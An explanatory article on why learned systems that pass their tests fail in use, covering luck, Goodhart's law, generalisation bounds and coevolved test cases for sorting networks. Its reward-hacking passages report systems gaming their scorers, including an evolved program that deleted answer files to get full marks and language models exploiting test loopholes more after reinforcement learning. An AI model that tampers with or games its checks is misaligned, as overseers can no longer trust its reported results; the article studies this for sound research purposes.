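# Closing the gap between test scores and real performance in learned systems: simplicity pressure, adversarial tests and pruning

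## Why a system that passes its tests can fail in use

Engineers write most software by hand, but they obtain some of it by search. A procedure produces many candidate solutions, and the engineers score each one on a set of test cases and keep whichever scores best. A test case is an input, a game level or a task on which a candidate earns a score during training, search or evaluation. The candidates may be short programs, robot controllers, or neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The engineers select for the score, but they want real performance, meaning good results on the inputs the system will receive in use. The two usually go together, but a system chosen for its score often does worse on new inputs.

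Evolution, reinforcement learning and gradient training all change a system repeatedly to improve its score. Evolutionary search copies the best-scoring candidates with random changes, scores the copies, and repeats. Reinforcement learning lets a system act in an environment and makes the actions that led to reward more likely next time. Gradient training works out which way to change each weight in a neural network to reduce the error on the training examples, then moves the weight a small step that way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes optimisation loosely enough to cover all three, as a search that yields a sequence of candidates and tends to move towards those with higher scores.

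The gap is the score on the test cases used for selection minus the score on new inputs. A classifier that gets 98% of its test cases right and 90% of new ones has a gap of 8 percentage points. Overfitting can cause a gap because the candidate fits features of the test cases that do not hold for new inputs. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the engineers want. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

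To measure the gap between test scores and real performance, evaluators must keep some tests hidden from both the system and the search that produces it. These held-out tests are used only for measurement, while the system or the search can optimise against the visible tests. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses this split to define a hack in code-writing models as a solution that scores above a set threshold on the tests used in training but below another on a "gold" test suite never used in training.

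### How luck grows with the search

Suppose a candidate has no ability at the task and guesses at random on each yes-or-no test, with probability 1/2 of being right. Its chance of passing ten tests is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. An engineer who tries 1,000 such candidates should expect about one to pass everything. With 1,000,000 candidates, about 977 will. Each of those 977 has a perfect test score but will get only half of new inputs right, a gap of 50 points. With twenty tests, the chance of passing them all falls to 1 in 1,048,576, so a million candidates will produce about one lucky pass.

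| Candidates tried | Lucky passes, 10 tests | Lucky passes, 20 tests | Lucky passes, 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 | about 0.001 | about 0.000001 |
| 1,000,000 | about 977 | about 1 | about 0.001 |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 977,000 | about 954 | about 1 |

In general, N candidates and n tests leave N/2^n lucky passes on average, so each doubling of the number of candidates requires one more test to keep that average the same. Even when the average is about one, the chance of at least one lucky pass is above 60%. Reducing that chance to below 1% for a million candidates takes 27 tests.

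If one of the million candidates really can do the task, it passes all ten tests, but so do about 977 others, and the scores give no reason to prefer it. An engineer who picks at random among the perfect scores has roughly a 1 in 978 chance of choosing it.

The coin-toss model is too pessimistic in some ways. Real tests often have more than two possible answers, which makes a lucky pass less likely, and a million slightly different copies of one program are not a million independent tosses. But the model is far too optimistic in assuming that trials are blind. Suppose a candidate stores a separate yes or no for each test, and a search flips one stored answer at a time, keeping each change that raises the score. The search needs at most one flip per test, and no number of tests rules the candidate out as long as it has room to store another answer. A compiler that had memorised the expected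 output of every program in its test suite would be a full-size example. The important factor is therefore how much room a program has. Since there are only so many short programs, counting them turns the arithmetic above into a proper bound.

Developers can also pick the best of many noisy scores on public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by having users give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models, under a policy that let a few companies publish only their best result. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the same leaderboard. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the highest score would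 still be about two standard errors above the variant's true level. The more votes each score is based on, the smaller this inflation is.

### Three sources of the gap

The coin-toss model describes failures that come from a lucky fit to a finite sample. For example, a team might pick a junk-mail filter by its score on forty emails. If every junk message among the forty happens to have an even number of words and every genuine one an odd number, a filter that only checks whether the word count is even would get a perfect score. Testing it on forty new emails from the same inbox would show that it can't identify junk mail.

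When test conditions differ in kind from those in use, new tests of the same kind do not reveal the problem. For example, a delivery robot might complete 100,000 trial runs on dry concrete in a warehouse, then slip on the first wet pavement it meets. Its excellent test score would not be due to luck, because another 100,000 runs in the warehouse would give the same score.

The difference between test conditions and use can be subtle. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of evolution experiments run on computers. In one experiment, simulated agents had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers reshuffled the answers every generation so that evolution could not build them in. High-scoring neural networks evolved, but they had almost no internal connections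 and barely used their sensory input. The experimenters had always presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could score well by reversing whatever had worked last time. More tests in the same order would have kept producing high scores, and the researchers fixed the problem by randomising the order.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two sources for image classifiers. Researchers had spent nearly a decade tuning models against the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and this kind of repeated selection should produce lucky fits. The team rebuilt both test sets from the original image sources, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and new models on them. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went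 from 83% to 72%. Sampling error on the new ImageNet set was only about one point either way.

The later models lost less than the early ones, and the ranking of the models barely changed. If luck were the main cause, the later models should have lost the most, because they had been through more rounds of tuning. Luck is also unlikely to explain much of the drop because both original test sets held thousands of images, and gaining much by luck on that many would take an enormous search. Recht and colleagues found that they could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their pool of candidates. They concluded that the drop came mainly from a slight difference in kind between the old and new images. Such a difference can lower scores by eleven points even when it is too small for people carefully copying the original procedure to notice.

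The remaining source of failure is a solution that acts on the scorer instead of the task. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary system for repairing faulty programs, which scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, all from programs that were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it found nothing to compare. In another run, on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. The system produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

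The empty list passed a weak test, while the deletion changed the testing machinery. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models go wrong, distinguishes exploiting visible tests from manipulating the environment in which they run. Skalse and colleagues think this distinction is somewhat imprecise, because a reward could in principle forbid tampering like any other bad behaviour. It still matters for measurement, because a candidate that returns an empty list fails once a test checks the list's contents, but one that has disabled the scorer also gets full marks on held-out inputs if the same scorer marks them. The measured gap is then zero, although the real gap is as large as it can be.

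Lehman and colleagues add that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. Training for reward may also make such exploits more common. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while a related model with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. This result comes from one pair of models under one protocol, and the survey calls it only suggestive.

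### Goodhart's law and hackable rewards

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern in past statistics is likely to break down when someone starts using it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms, three of which match the sources above fairly well.

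In Manheim and Garrabrant's "regressional" mechanism, a candidate scores well partly by luck. If the measured score is M = G + noise, where G is the goal, selecting for high M selects for both high G and favourable noise. When goal and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, candidates that score 4 points above the mean are, on average, only 2 points above the mean on the goal. They regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly benign, because the selected candidates are still better than average, though by less than their scores suggest.

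Tests that differ from use correspond to the "extremal" mechanism, in which selection pushes the system into a region where the old link between score and goal no longer holds. Acting on the scorer is a form of the "causal" mechanism, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. The fourth mechanism, "adversarial", requires a second party with its own goals. In a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, for example, people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

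Selecting hard on a proxy can waste effort or do actual damage, depending on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when the discrepancy between goal and measure has a long tail, so that huge errors are uncommon but not negligible, pushing the measure further can worsen results on the goal.

Skalse and colleagues ask whether improving the proxy could ever make the true result worse. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) such that the proxy ranks the first higher and the true reward ranks the second higher. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is not hackable, because no change in which rooms are cleaned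 raises the proxy reward while lowering the true value. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and has a true value of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 and has a true value of 2.

With three rooms and a yes-or-no choice for each, safe proxies exist, and Skalse and colleagues prove that some always exist for a finite set of policies that differ in behaviour. Once the robot may mix its actions at random in any proportion, the only safe proxies left are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score, which leaves the robot nothing to learn from. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each situation, and free mixing lets those frequencies shift slightly in every direction.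 With any other proxy, some small shift raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it proves only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that a search will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and cite an earlier experimental study in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. A later definition, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), is less strict. It starts from a proxy that tracks the true reward under some ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts a result as reward hacking only if the optimised policy does worse than that base on the true reward. Still, the practical advice in Skalse and colleagues, which follows from the strict definition, is to limit either the set of policies available to the search or how hard it optimises.

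### Three remedies and their targets

Engineers add a simplicity penalty during the search, which lowers the ranking of larger or more complex candidates. This is meant to reduce the chance of choosing a candidate that passes the tests by luck. A small candidate has no room to store a separate answer to every test, and there are far fewer small candidates than large ones, so fewer of them are likely to pass by chance.

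Adversarial and randomised testing changes the tests, not the candidates. An adversarial test is chosen by a person or a second program because the current candidate is likely to fail it, while a randomised test is produced by a generator instead of taken from a fixed list. These methods mainly address the difference between tests and use, but a steady supply of new tests also makes candidates less likely to pass by luck, and searching for failures may expose a candidate that returns empty lists. Each new test input needs a correct answer, and the source of that answer is called an oracle.

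Removing parts begins once the search has a finished solution. Simplification shortens a program without changing its test results, and pruning removes weights or units from a neural network. The aim is again to reduce lucky fit, especially by removing parts of the solution that help with only a few test cases.

None of the three methods, simplicity pressure, adversarial tests and pruning, directly addresses the problem of a candidate that can access its own scorer. In the program-repair cases that Lehman and colleagues describe, the researchers dealt with this problem by rewriting the scoring code or forbidding the behaviour.

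## What theory guarantees for simple programs

The coin-toss comparison between the number of candidates and the number of tests also works for a whole programming language, because there are few short programs (at most 2^k fit in k bits). Learning theorists have used this to prove a limit on how often a short program that passes its tests can fail on new inputs. They call this limit an Occam bound, after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

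### Deriving the Occam bound

Let a program's error rate e be the share of inputs it would get wrong in use. It passes one random test with probability 1 − e, and n independent random tests with probability (1 − e)^n, which is at most exp(−en), as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes for classifiers. A program that gets 10% of inputs wrong therefore passes 100 such tests with probability at most exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

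A search may consider many programs, and their chances of passing by luck add up. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) covers the simplest case, a fixed list of M programs, where the chance that at least one bad program passes is at most M × (1 − e)^n. Programs in a programming language can be arbitrarily long, so there is no such M, and the sum has to give long programs less weight.

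The usual weight is 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits. If no complete program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality, and coin tosses show why it holds. If we toss a fair coin for each bit and stop as soon as the bits form a complete program, the chance of producing a particular L-bit program is 2^−L. Each run produces at most one program, so the chances add up to at most 1.

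Now choose a small probability d of being misled, and give each program a share of it equal to d × 2^−L. A program's chance of passing is no larger than its share once exp(−en) ≤ d × 2^−L. Taking logarithms, this happens once e reaches (L × ln 2 + ln(1/d))/n. The chance that any program with a higher error rate than its own limit passes every test is then at most the sum of the shares, which is at most d. So with probability at least 1 − d, every program that passes all n tests satisfies

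error rate ≤ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the bound in this form for the shortest program that passes. With d = 0.05, the bound gives these limits.

| Program length | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 7.2% | 0.72% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 bits | 70% | 7.0% | 0.70% |
| 10,000 bits | no limit (over 100%) | 69% | 6.9% |

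A limit of 70% is nearly useless, since tossing a coin gets only half of yes-or-no inputs wrong. Part of the excess comes from rounding (1 − e)^n up to exp(−en), but without the rounding the limit is still 50.1%. A 1,000-bit program is also very short, at 125 characters of plain text, or a line or two of code. Higher confidence raises the limit only slightly. For a 100-bit program, cutting d from 0.05 to 0.001 raises it from 7.2% to 7.6%.

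The bound guarantees little for a candidate that stores a separate answer for every test. If the answers follow no pattern, storing 1,000 of them takes about 1,000 bits, so the bound is near 70%. Adding tests doesn't help, because the table of answers grows at the same rate.

The limit doesn't depend on how many candidates the search tried, unlike the number of lucky passes in the coin-toss model. The Occam bound covers every program in the language from the start, so only the length of the chosen program matters. If the correct rule takes k bits, the shortest program that passes every test is at most k bits long. A short correct rule therefore guarantees a useful limit for the program returned by an exhaustive search that tries shorter programs first.

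Most real systems fail a few tests, and for them the guarantee is weaker. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a version in which the error rate is at most the share of tests failed plus √((L × ln 2 + ln(1/d))/(2n)). For a 100-bit program, the added term is 19 percentage points with 1,000 tests and 7 points with about 7,000.

### A language fixed in advance

The bound applies only if the language is chosen before anyone sees the tests, because a language chosen afterwards could give a one-bit name to a memorised table of answers. For the same reason, a twelve-character command that calls a huge library counts as a short program only if the library was part of the language before the tests existed.

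The choice of language can matter a great deal. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives a code for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree of depth D takes 2^D + D + 1 bits, nearly all of them for the answers at the ends of the branches. A tree of depth 5 takes 38 bits, and if it passes 1,000 tests, its error rate is at most 2.9%. At depth 10, the code takes 1,035 bits and the limit is 72%. An engineer who expects a particular deep tree could give it a short code in advance, but the codes for some other trees would then be longer. A correct guess tightens the limit, but according to the textbook, prior information that doesn't match the data can loosen it.

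Generality alone weakens the guarantee only slightly. Yang and colleagues point out that replacing a specialist's list of programs with one a million times longer adds about 20 bits to each program's description. With 1,000 tests, that raises the limit by 1.4 percentage points.

### Tests that resemble use

The derivation multiplied the chances of passing separate tests, so it holds only if the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. If they come from a different distribution, preferring short programs can worsen real performance, because the shortest program that passes may rely on a quirk of the tests, as the food-and-poison networks did.

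Yang and colleagues find the same problem in language models that solve nested calculations. One kind of model writes all its working into a single text, which it can read in full. A recursive model starts a new text for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. In training, the result of an inner subproblem sometimes stays visible and happens to equal the final answer, so the single-text model can learn to copy it instead of calculating. Copying can be the shorter rule, in which case a preference for simplicity will select it. With enough data, the single-text models caught up with the recursive ones on new problems of the training kind, but their accuracy collapsed on calculations only modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive models stayed accurate.

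Adversarial tests deliberately break the assumption that test inputs are drawn at random from the inputs seen in use. Suppose a program fails on 1 input in 10,000. A suite of 1,000 random tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time, but a tester who looks for awkward inputs may find it in minutes. Any valid input that breaks a program is evidence of a real fault, so adversarial tests are good for rejecting candidates, but they can't estimate the error rate. If the tester collects 200 failing inputs in a suite of 1,000, the program fails 20% of the suite but only 0.01% of inputs in use.

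Passing an adversarial suite doesn't put a limit on a program's error rate either. The factor (1 − e)^n assumes that every test has a chance e of exposing a fault, but a tester who keeps trying one kind of input may have almost no chance of exposing faults elsewhere. Engineers can still use adversarial tests to choose among the programs that pass the random tests, because the Occam bound covers every program at once. The bound holds as long as n counts only the random tests.

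### How held-out tests wear out

For a finished program, held-out tests give a far better guarantee than simplicity does. If engineers choose a program before drawing 1,000 fresh random tests, the bound on its error rate doesn't depend on its length, because there is only one program to consider. If it passes all 1,000, its error rate is at most ln(1/d)/n, which is 0.3% at 95% confidence (d = 0.05, n = 1,000). The bound is 7.2% for a 100-bit program that the search chose using the tests.

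Reusing the held-out tests on a list of programs fixed beforehand weakens the guarantee only a little. With 1,000 programs on the list, the upper limit on the failure rate of any program that passes every test rises from 0.3% to 1.0%. That limit may not hold if earlier results influence what the engineers try next.

Suppose researchers have 1,000 held-out yes-or-no questions and 100 classifiers that guess at random. They score each classifier on these questions, reverse the answers of any that gets less than half right, and let all 100 vote. Each classifier now usually matches slightly more than half of the held-out answers, and voting combines these small advantages. The combined classifier will get about 60% on the held-out set, or about 79% if it is built from 1,000 random classifiers, but it will still get 50% on new questions. The researchers have overfit the held-out set using only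 the scores, without looking at any of the answers.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Dwork and colleagues, proposes a remedy called Thresholdout. The analyst can study the training data freely but can use the held-out data only through an algorithm. When she asks how well a candidate does, the algorithm compares the candidate's training and held-out scores. If they roughly agree, it returns the training score, so she learns almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with noise added. The guarantee holds however she chooses her questions, but the algorithm can report only a limited number of disagreements before the held-out set is used up.

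Results on the image test sets that Recht and colleagues rebuilt indicate that, in practice, repeated use may wear out a test set more slowly than the voting example suggests. Researchers trying to build better classifiers extract much less information from each score than someone trying to exploit the scores.

### Does simplicity itself help?

In *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery* (1999), Pedro Domingos rejected the common reading of the razor, that the simpler of two models with the same training error is likely to do better on new data. He did accept that people should prefer the simpler of two models that do equally well on new data, because simplicity is useful in itself.

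The bound depends on committing in advance to a small set of programs, not on those programs being simple in the ordinary sense. An engineer could pick 1,000 enormously complicated programs before seeing any tests and give each a 10-bit name, and they would all count as short. Simplicity helps only to the extent that the rules people need in practice are short in the languages they use.

Webb, in *Occam's razor in machine learning*, calls the preference for less complex classifiers misguided. His evidence is software that adds branches to finished decision trees while reducing their error on new data. This doesn't contradict the Occam bound, which is only an upper limit on the error rate. A long program with a limit of 70% may still have an error rate of 1%.

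Large neural networks made the dispute more pressing. A network with a million weights, stored at 32 bits each, has a description of 32 million bits. If it classifies 50,000 training images perfectly, the formula limits its error rate to about 44,000%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that the problem went beyond this formula. They trained image networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted those labels. Networks of the same kind generalised well when the labels were real. Older theories measure how much a whole class of models could fit, and this class could fit even random labels, so those theories couldn't explain why the networks did well on real ones.

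In 2019, Belkin and colleagues described another puzzle, which they called double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its error on new data first falls and then rises as it begins to fit noise, as textbooks predict. But once the model is big enough to fit all the training data, adding more parameters can make the error fall again. A linear model shows how this can happen. With about as many parameters as data points, there may be only one way to fit every point, including the noise, and it can require extreme parameter values. With many more parameters, there are infinitely many exact fits, and the standard method picks the one whose parameters are smallest overall, which tends to be smoother.

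Wilson argues that neither result is unique to neural networks or requires a new theory. He traces double descent back at least to 1989 and reproduces both effects with simple models. One is a 150th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It can fit pure noise perfectly, but it mostly uses the low powers when the data follow a simple curve. He also fitted polynomials to three problems with varying amounts of data. In every case, a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial.

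On this view, complexity should be measured by the length of the shortest description of the trained network, not by its number of parameters. That description may be far shorter than the list of weights. The random-label experiment is a good test of this measure. Zhang and colleagues themselves proposed that a useful measure of complexity must distinguish networks trained on real labels from those trained on random ones. Wilson cites work on handwritten digits in which the bounds were informative for real data but not for noisy data.

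### PAC-Bayes and compressed networks

Describing every weight exactly is wasteful if many nearby settings work equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by covering a distribution over models, Q, instead of a single one. Before seeing the data, the theorist fixes another distribution, P, which plays the part of the programming language. In a common form, with probability at least 1 − d,

average error of Q ≤ average training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/d)) / (2n))

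The term KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. If P gives equal weight to 1,024 programs and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,024, or 10 bits, which is the length of a label that identifies one program among 1,024. If 256 of the programs work equally well and Q spreads its weight evenly over them, the divergence is only ln 4, or 2 bits. When P weights programs by 2^−L and Q puts all its weight on one program, the formula becomes almost the same as the Occam bound for programs that fail some tests.

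To get a bound for an actual network, researchers need a short description of it. They can shorten the description by pruning the network or by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. They then compress the resulting file, count its bits and put the total into the formula. According to Wilson, *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) used compression to get an upper bound of 16.6% on the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, where guessing would give an error of 90%.

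Useful guarantees were harder to obtain for language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first bounds better than random guessing, but only for models trained in such a restricted form that they wrote ungrammatical text. Its method had to treat each document as one test, and a training set contains far fewer documents than words. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead counted tokens, the words and word fragments that a model predicts one at a time. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, stored at 2 bits per weight, the upper bound on the error in predicting the next token was 47.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 58.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Random guessing would be wrong 99.99% of the time. The larger model's bound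 was worse because its longer description outweighed its better predictions.

Token counting limits the 2024 bounds to contexts that already occur in the data, with a new next token drawn for each one.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the formula by using the fact that a model's loss varies little from token to token. In their example, a typical model has a training loss of about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the bound allows a gap of up to 1.8, for a total of 3.8. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 7 tokens, and 3.8 to choosing among about 45. Random guessing from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a loss of about 11 nats, so the guaranteed loss is far better than chance, but it still allows a much worse model than the training loss suggests.

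*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) claims the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of parameters. The method encodes a network as instructions for retraining it. A "student" model generates random batches of text from a known seed, a "teacher" trained on real data selects one, and the student learns from it. Anyone with the starting student, the seed and the list of selections can rebuild the final student exactly. A selection takes many bits only when teacher and student disagree, and the total comes to about 1 bit per parameter. In Finzi and colleagues' worked example, that figure would cut the allowed gap from 1.8 nats to roughly 0.7.

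With this code, larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. Qiu and colleagues also trained a model with repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but its description grew so quickly that the bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, as expected if the model had begun to memorise.

These guarantees apply to the compressed network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that they may not hold for the original network, which is the one people usually want to know about. The new code has the same limitation because it describes the student, not the teacher.

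A model's short description also doesn't explain why training found a model that could be described so briefly. Finzi and colleagues concede this about their own work, and Wilson, an author of all four language-model papers, calls it an open question why large models prefer compressible solutions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, write that applying Occam's razor to large networks is still debated. They propose a measure that engineers can compute from the training data alone. Models are trained on successively larger portions of the data, and each is tested on the next portion. The measure is the sum of their losses minus the final model's loss on all the data. Its correlation with the generalisation error exceeded 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which makes it a promising way to compare image networks, but two similar sets of small images are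 weak evidence that it works more widely.

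## Sorting networks evolved against evolving test cases

Random tests are good for estimating an error rate but can be poor at guiding a search. *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes a search for sorting networks that stalled partly because nearly every candidate passed nearly every test. Hillis then evolved the tests alongside the networks. Sorting networks are an unusually good example because a researcher can test one completely.

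### A task with a complete test

A sorting network puts a list of numbers in order through a fixed series of exchanges. Each exchange compares the numbers in two set positions and swaps them if the larger one comes first. The series is the same for every list, so engineers can build it into hardware. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) gives a network that sorts any four numbers in five exchanges. Here it sorts the list 4, 9, 8, 2.

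| Positions compared | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 4, 8, 9, 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 2, 8, 9, 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 2, 8, 9, 4 (no swap) |
| 3 and 4 | 2, 8, 4, 9 |
| 2 and 3 | 2, 4, 8, 9 |

Sixteen different numbers can arrive in about 21 trillion orders, too many to test. But by the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s sorts every other list too, and there are only 2^16, or 65,536, such lists of length 16. To see why, suppose a network leaves a 7 ahead of a 5 in its output. Now suppose we replace every number above 5 in the input with a 1 and all the others with a 0. Whenever the network compares a 1 with a 0, it puts them in the same order as the numbers they replaced, and swapping two equal digits changes nothing. The network therefore leaves a 1 ahead of a 0. The same method turns any list the network fails to sort into a list of 0s and 1s that it also fails to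 sort.

A researcher can thus score networks on a small sample during the search and still measure their real performance exactly afterwards. The correct output for each test case is also trivial to find, since it is just the same numbers in order. Correct answers are harder to get when one language model writes code and another writes tests for it, or when researchers look for the worst-case inputs to an image classifier.

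The difficult part is making the network short. In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a method that needed 65 exchanges for 16 inputs, and they conjectured that this was the minimum. Others reduced the number to 63 and then 62, and in 1969 Green found a network with 60. Sergeev (2018), in *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks sorting 16*, still treated Green's network as the best known.

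### Hillis's two populations

Hillis evolved 65,536 networks at a time on a parallel computer. Each network carried two versions of a list of 60 exchanges. Where the versions agreed, the network got one exchange, and where they differed, it got both, so each network had between 60 and 120 exchanges. He started every network with the 32 exchanges that begin most of the shortest known designs and filled in the rest at random.

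That was a large head start, because after the 32 exchanges only 168 of the 65,536 patterns of 0s and 1s can still occur, and 17 of those are already in order. If the 16 positions are numbered from 0 to 15 in binary, the exchanges compare every pair of positions whose numbers differ in one digit.

In the first version of the experiment, a network's score was the share of a random sample of inputs that it sorted correctly. The higher-scoring half of the population bred, each network with a nearby mate on a two-dimensional grid. After up to 5,000 generations, the best networks had 65 exchanges, no better than Bose and Nelson's 1962 network.

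Hillis blamed two problems. The first was that the population got stuck at local optima, which are networks that any small change makes worse even though much better ones exist. Usually one solution, or a few with equal scores, appeared early and spread across the grid until progress stopped. *How Composite Novelty Overcomes Deception and Discovers Minimal Sorting Networks* calls the task deceptive because shortening a good network further may require a drastic change that at first makes it worse.

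The other problem was that the tests had become too easy. Suppose a network fails on 20 of the 65,536 inputs. A sample of 100 random tests will include one of those 20 only about 3% of the time, so the network nearly always gets the same score as a perfect one.

In the second version, Hillis added a population of what he called parasites, each a set of 10 to 20 test cases at one location on the grid. A parasite's score was the number of its tests that the network at the same location failed. The parasites bred and mutated much as the networks did. The best network from these runs had 61 exchanges, one more than Green's.

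Hillis claims two benefits from evolving the tests. First, it helps the networks escape local optima. When a flawed design becomes common, test sets that expose its flaw score well and multiply. The design's score then falls, and rarer designs can spread. He reports that runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with evolving test sets showed no such tendency after tens of thousands. Second, each network needs only a handful of tests per generation, because test sets that every network passes leave few descendants.

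Anyone can check the 61-exchange network by running all 65,536 inputs through it. The evidence that parasites made the difference is much weaker. Hillis gives one best length for each method and says that the runs with parasites were "consistently better", but he doesn't report how many runs he did, their average or their spread. The best of many runs will look better than the best of a few, just as the best of 27 private variants does on a leaderboard. The runs with parasites may also have been longer, since he mentions tens of thousands of generations for them and at most 5,000 for the others. He would count this as part of the benefit, because tests that take less compute make long runs practical, but it means we can't attribute the four-exchange improvement to better tests alone.

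Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but he described only the evolving tests in detail because they gave the most interesting results. Without a detailed comparison, a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from evolving the tests rather than just varying them.

### What later experiments found

Such gaps were common in the work that followed. Olsson complains in *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* that research on these methods had consisted mainly of single examples.

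Cartlidge ran a simplified version of Hillis's experiment with 30 runs per condition. His networks had 45 exchanges for 13 inputs, the shortest length known for that size, and started entirely at random. He tested each network on a set of 40 lists and measured real performance as the share of the 8,192 possible 0–1 inputs that it sorted. When any network could be paired with any test set, tests evolved to be as hard as possible did no better than random tests until the populations reached 100. This counts against evolving tests as a general recipe, but it hardly refutes Hillis, whose population was about 290 times as large as Cartlidge's largest.

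The best evidence for Hillis's idea comes from a different task. In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell evolved rules for cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all update together. Each cell's next digit depends on its own digit and those of its three neighbours on either side. The rule had to set all 149 cells in a row to whichever digit most of them held at the start.

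A crude rule fills the row with 0s unless it finds a long block of 1s, which it then expands. Rules like this get between 55% and 72% of difficult rows right. More sophisticated rules, which send patterns along the row that interact where they meet, do better. Pagie and Mitchell ran evolution 100 times with random test rows and 100 times with evolving ones, using 900 rules, nine test rows per rule and 5,000 generations in each run. Sophisticated rules appeared in 2 of the runs with random test rows and 86 of the runs with evolving test rows.

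The evolved tests worked by exploiting the crude rule. Many were rows of mostly 0s with one long block of 1s, or the reverse. To check whether these deceptive blocks mattered, Pagie and Mitchell let only the proportion of 1s evolve and placed the digits at random. The number of successful runs fell to 23, still far more than 2, so some of the advantage came from evolving a better range of difficulty rather than from targeting a particular weakness.

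The deceptive blocks also seem to have made the rules less accurate on new tests. The best sophisticated rules averaged 76% on fresh difficult rows when they had evolved against these blocks, compared with 80% when only the proportion of 1s in the tests evolved. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the first group had adapted to the peculiar patterns in their tests, which would be overfitting to adversarial tests. But the averages cover only successful runs, and the 23 successes in one group may not be comparable with the 86 in the other.

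Researchers have also set records without evolving the tests. Valsalam and Miikkulainen (2013), in *Using Symmetry and Evolutionary Search to Minimize Sorting Networks*, improved on long-standing results by using the problem's symmetry and learning which exchanges tend to occur in short networks.

### How the contest breaks down

Hillis's random tests stopped being useful when nearly every network passed them. Evolving tests can fail in the opposite way, by becoming so hard that every candidate scores zero. Researchers call either case disengagement. When all candidates have the same score, selection can't favour the better ones, and random mutation gradually makes the candidates worse.

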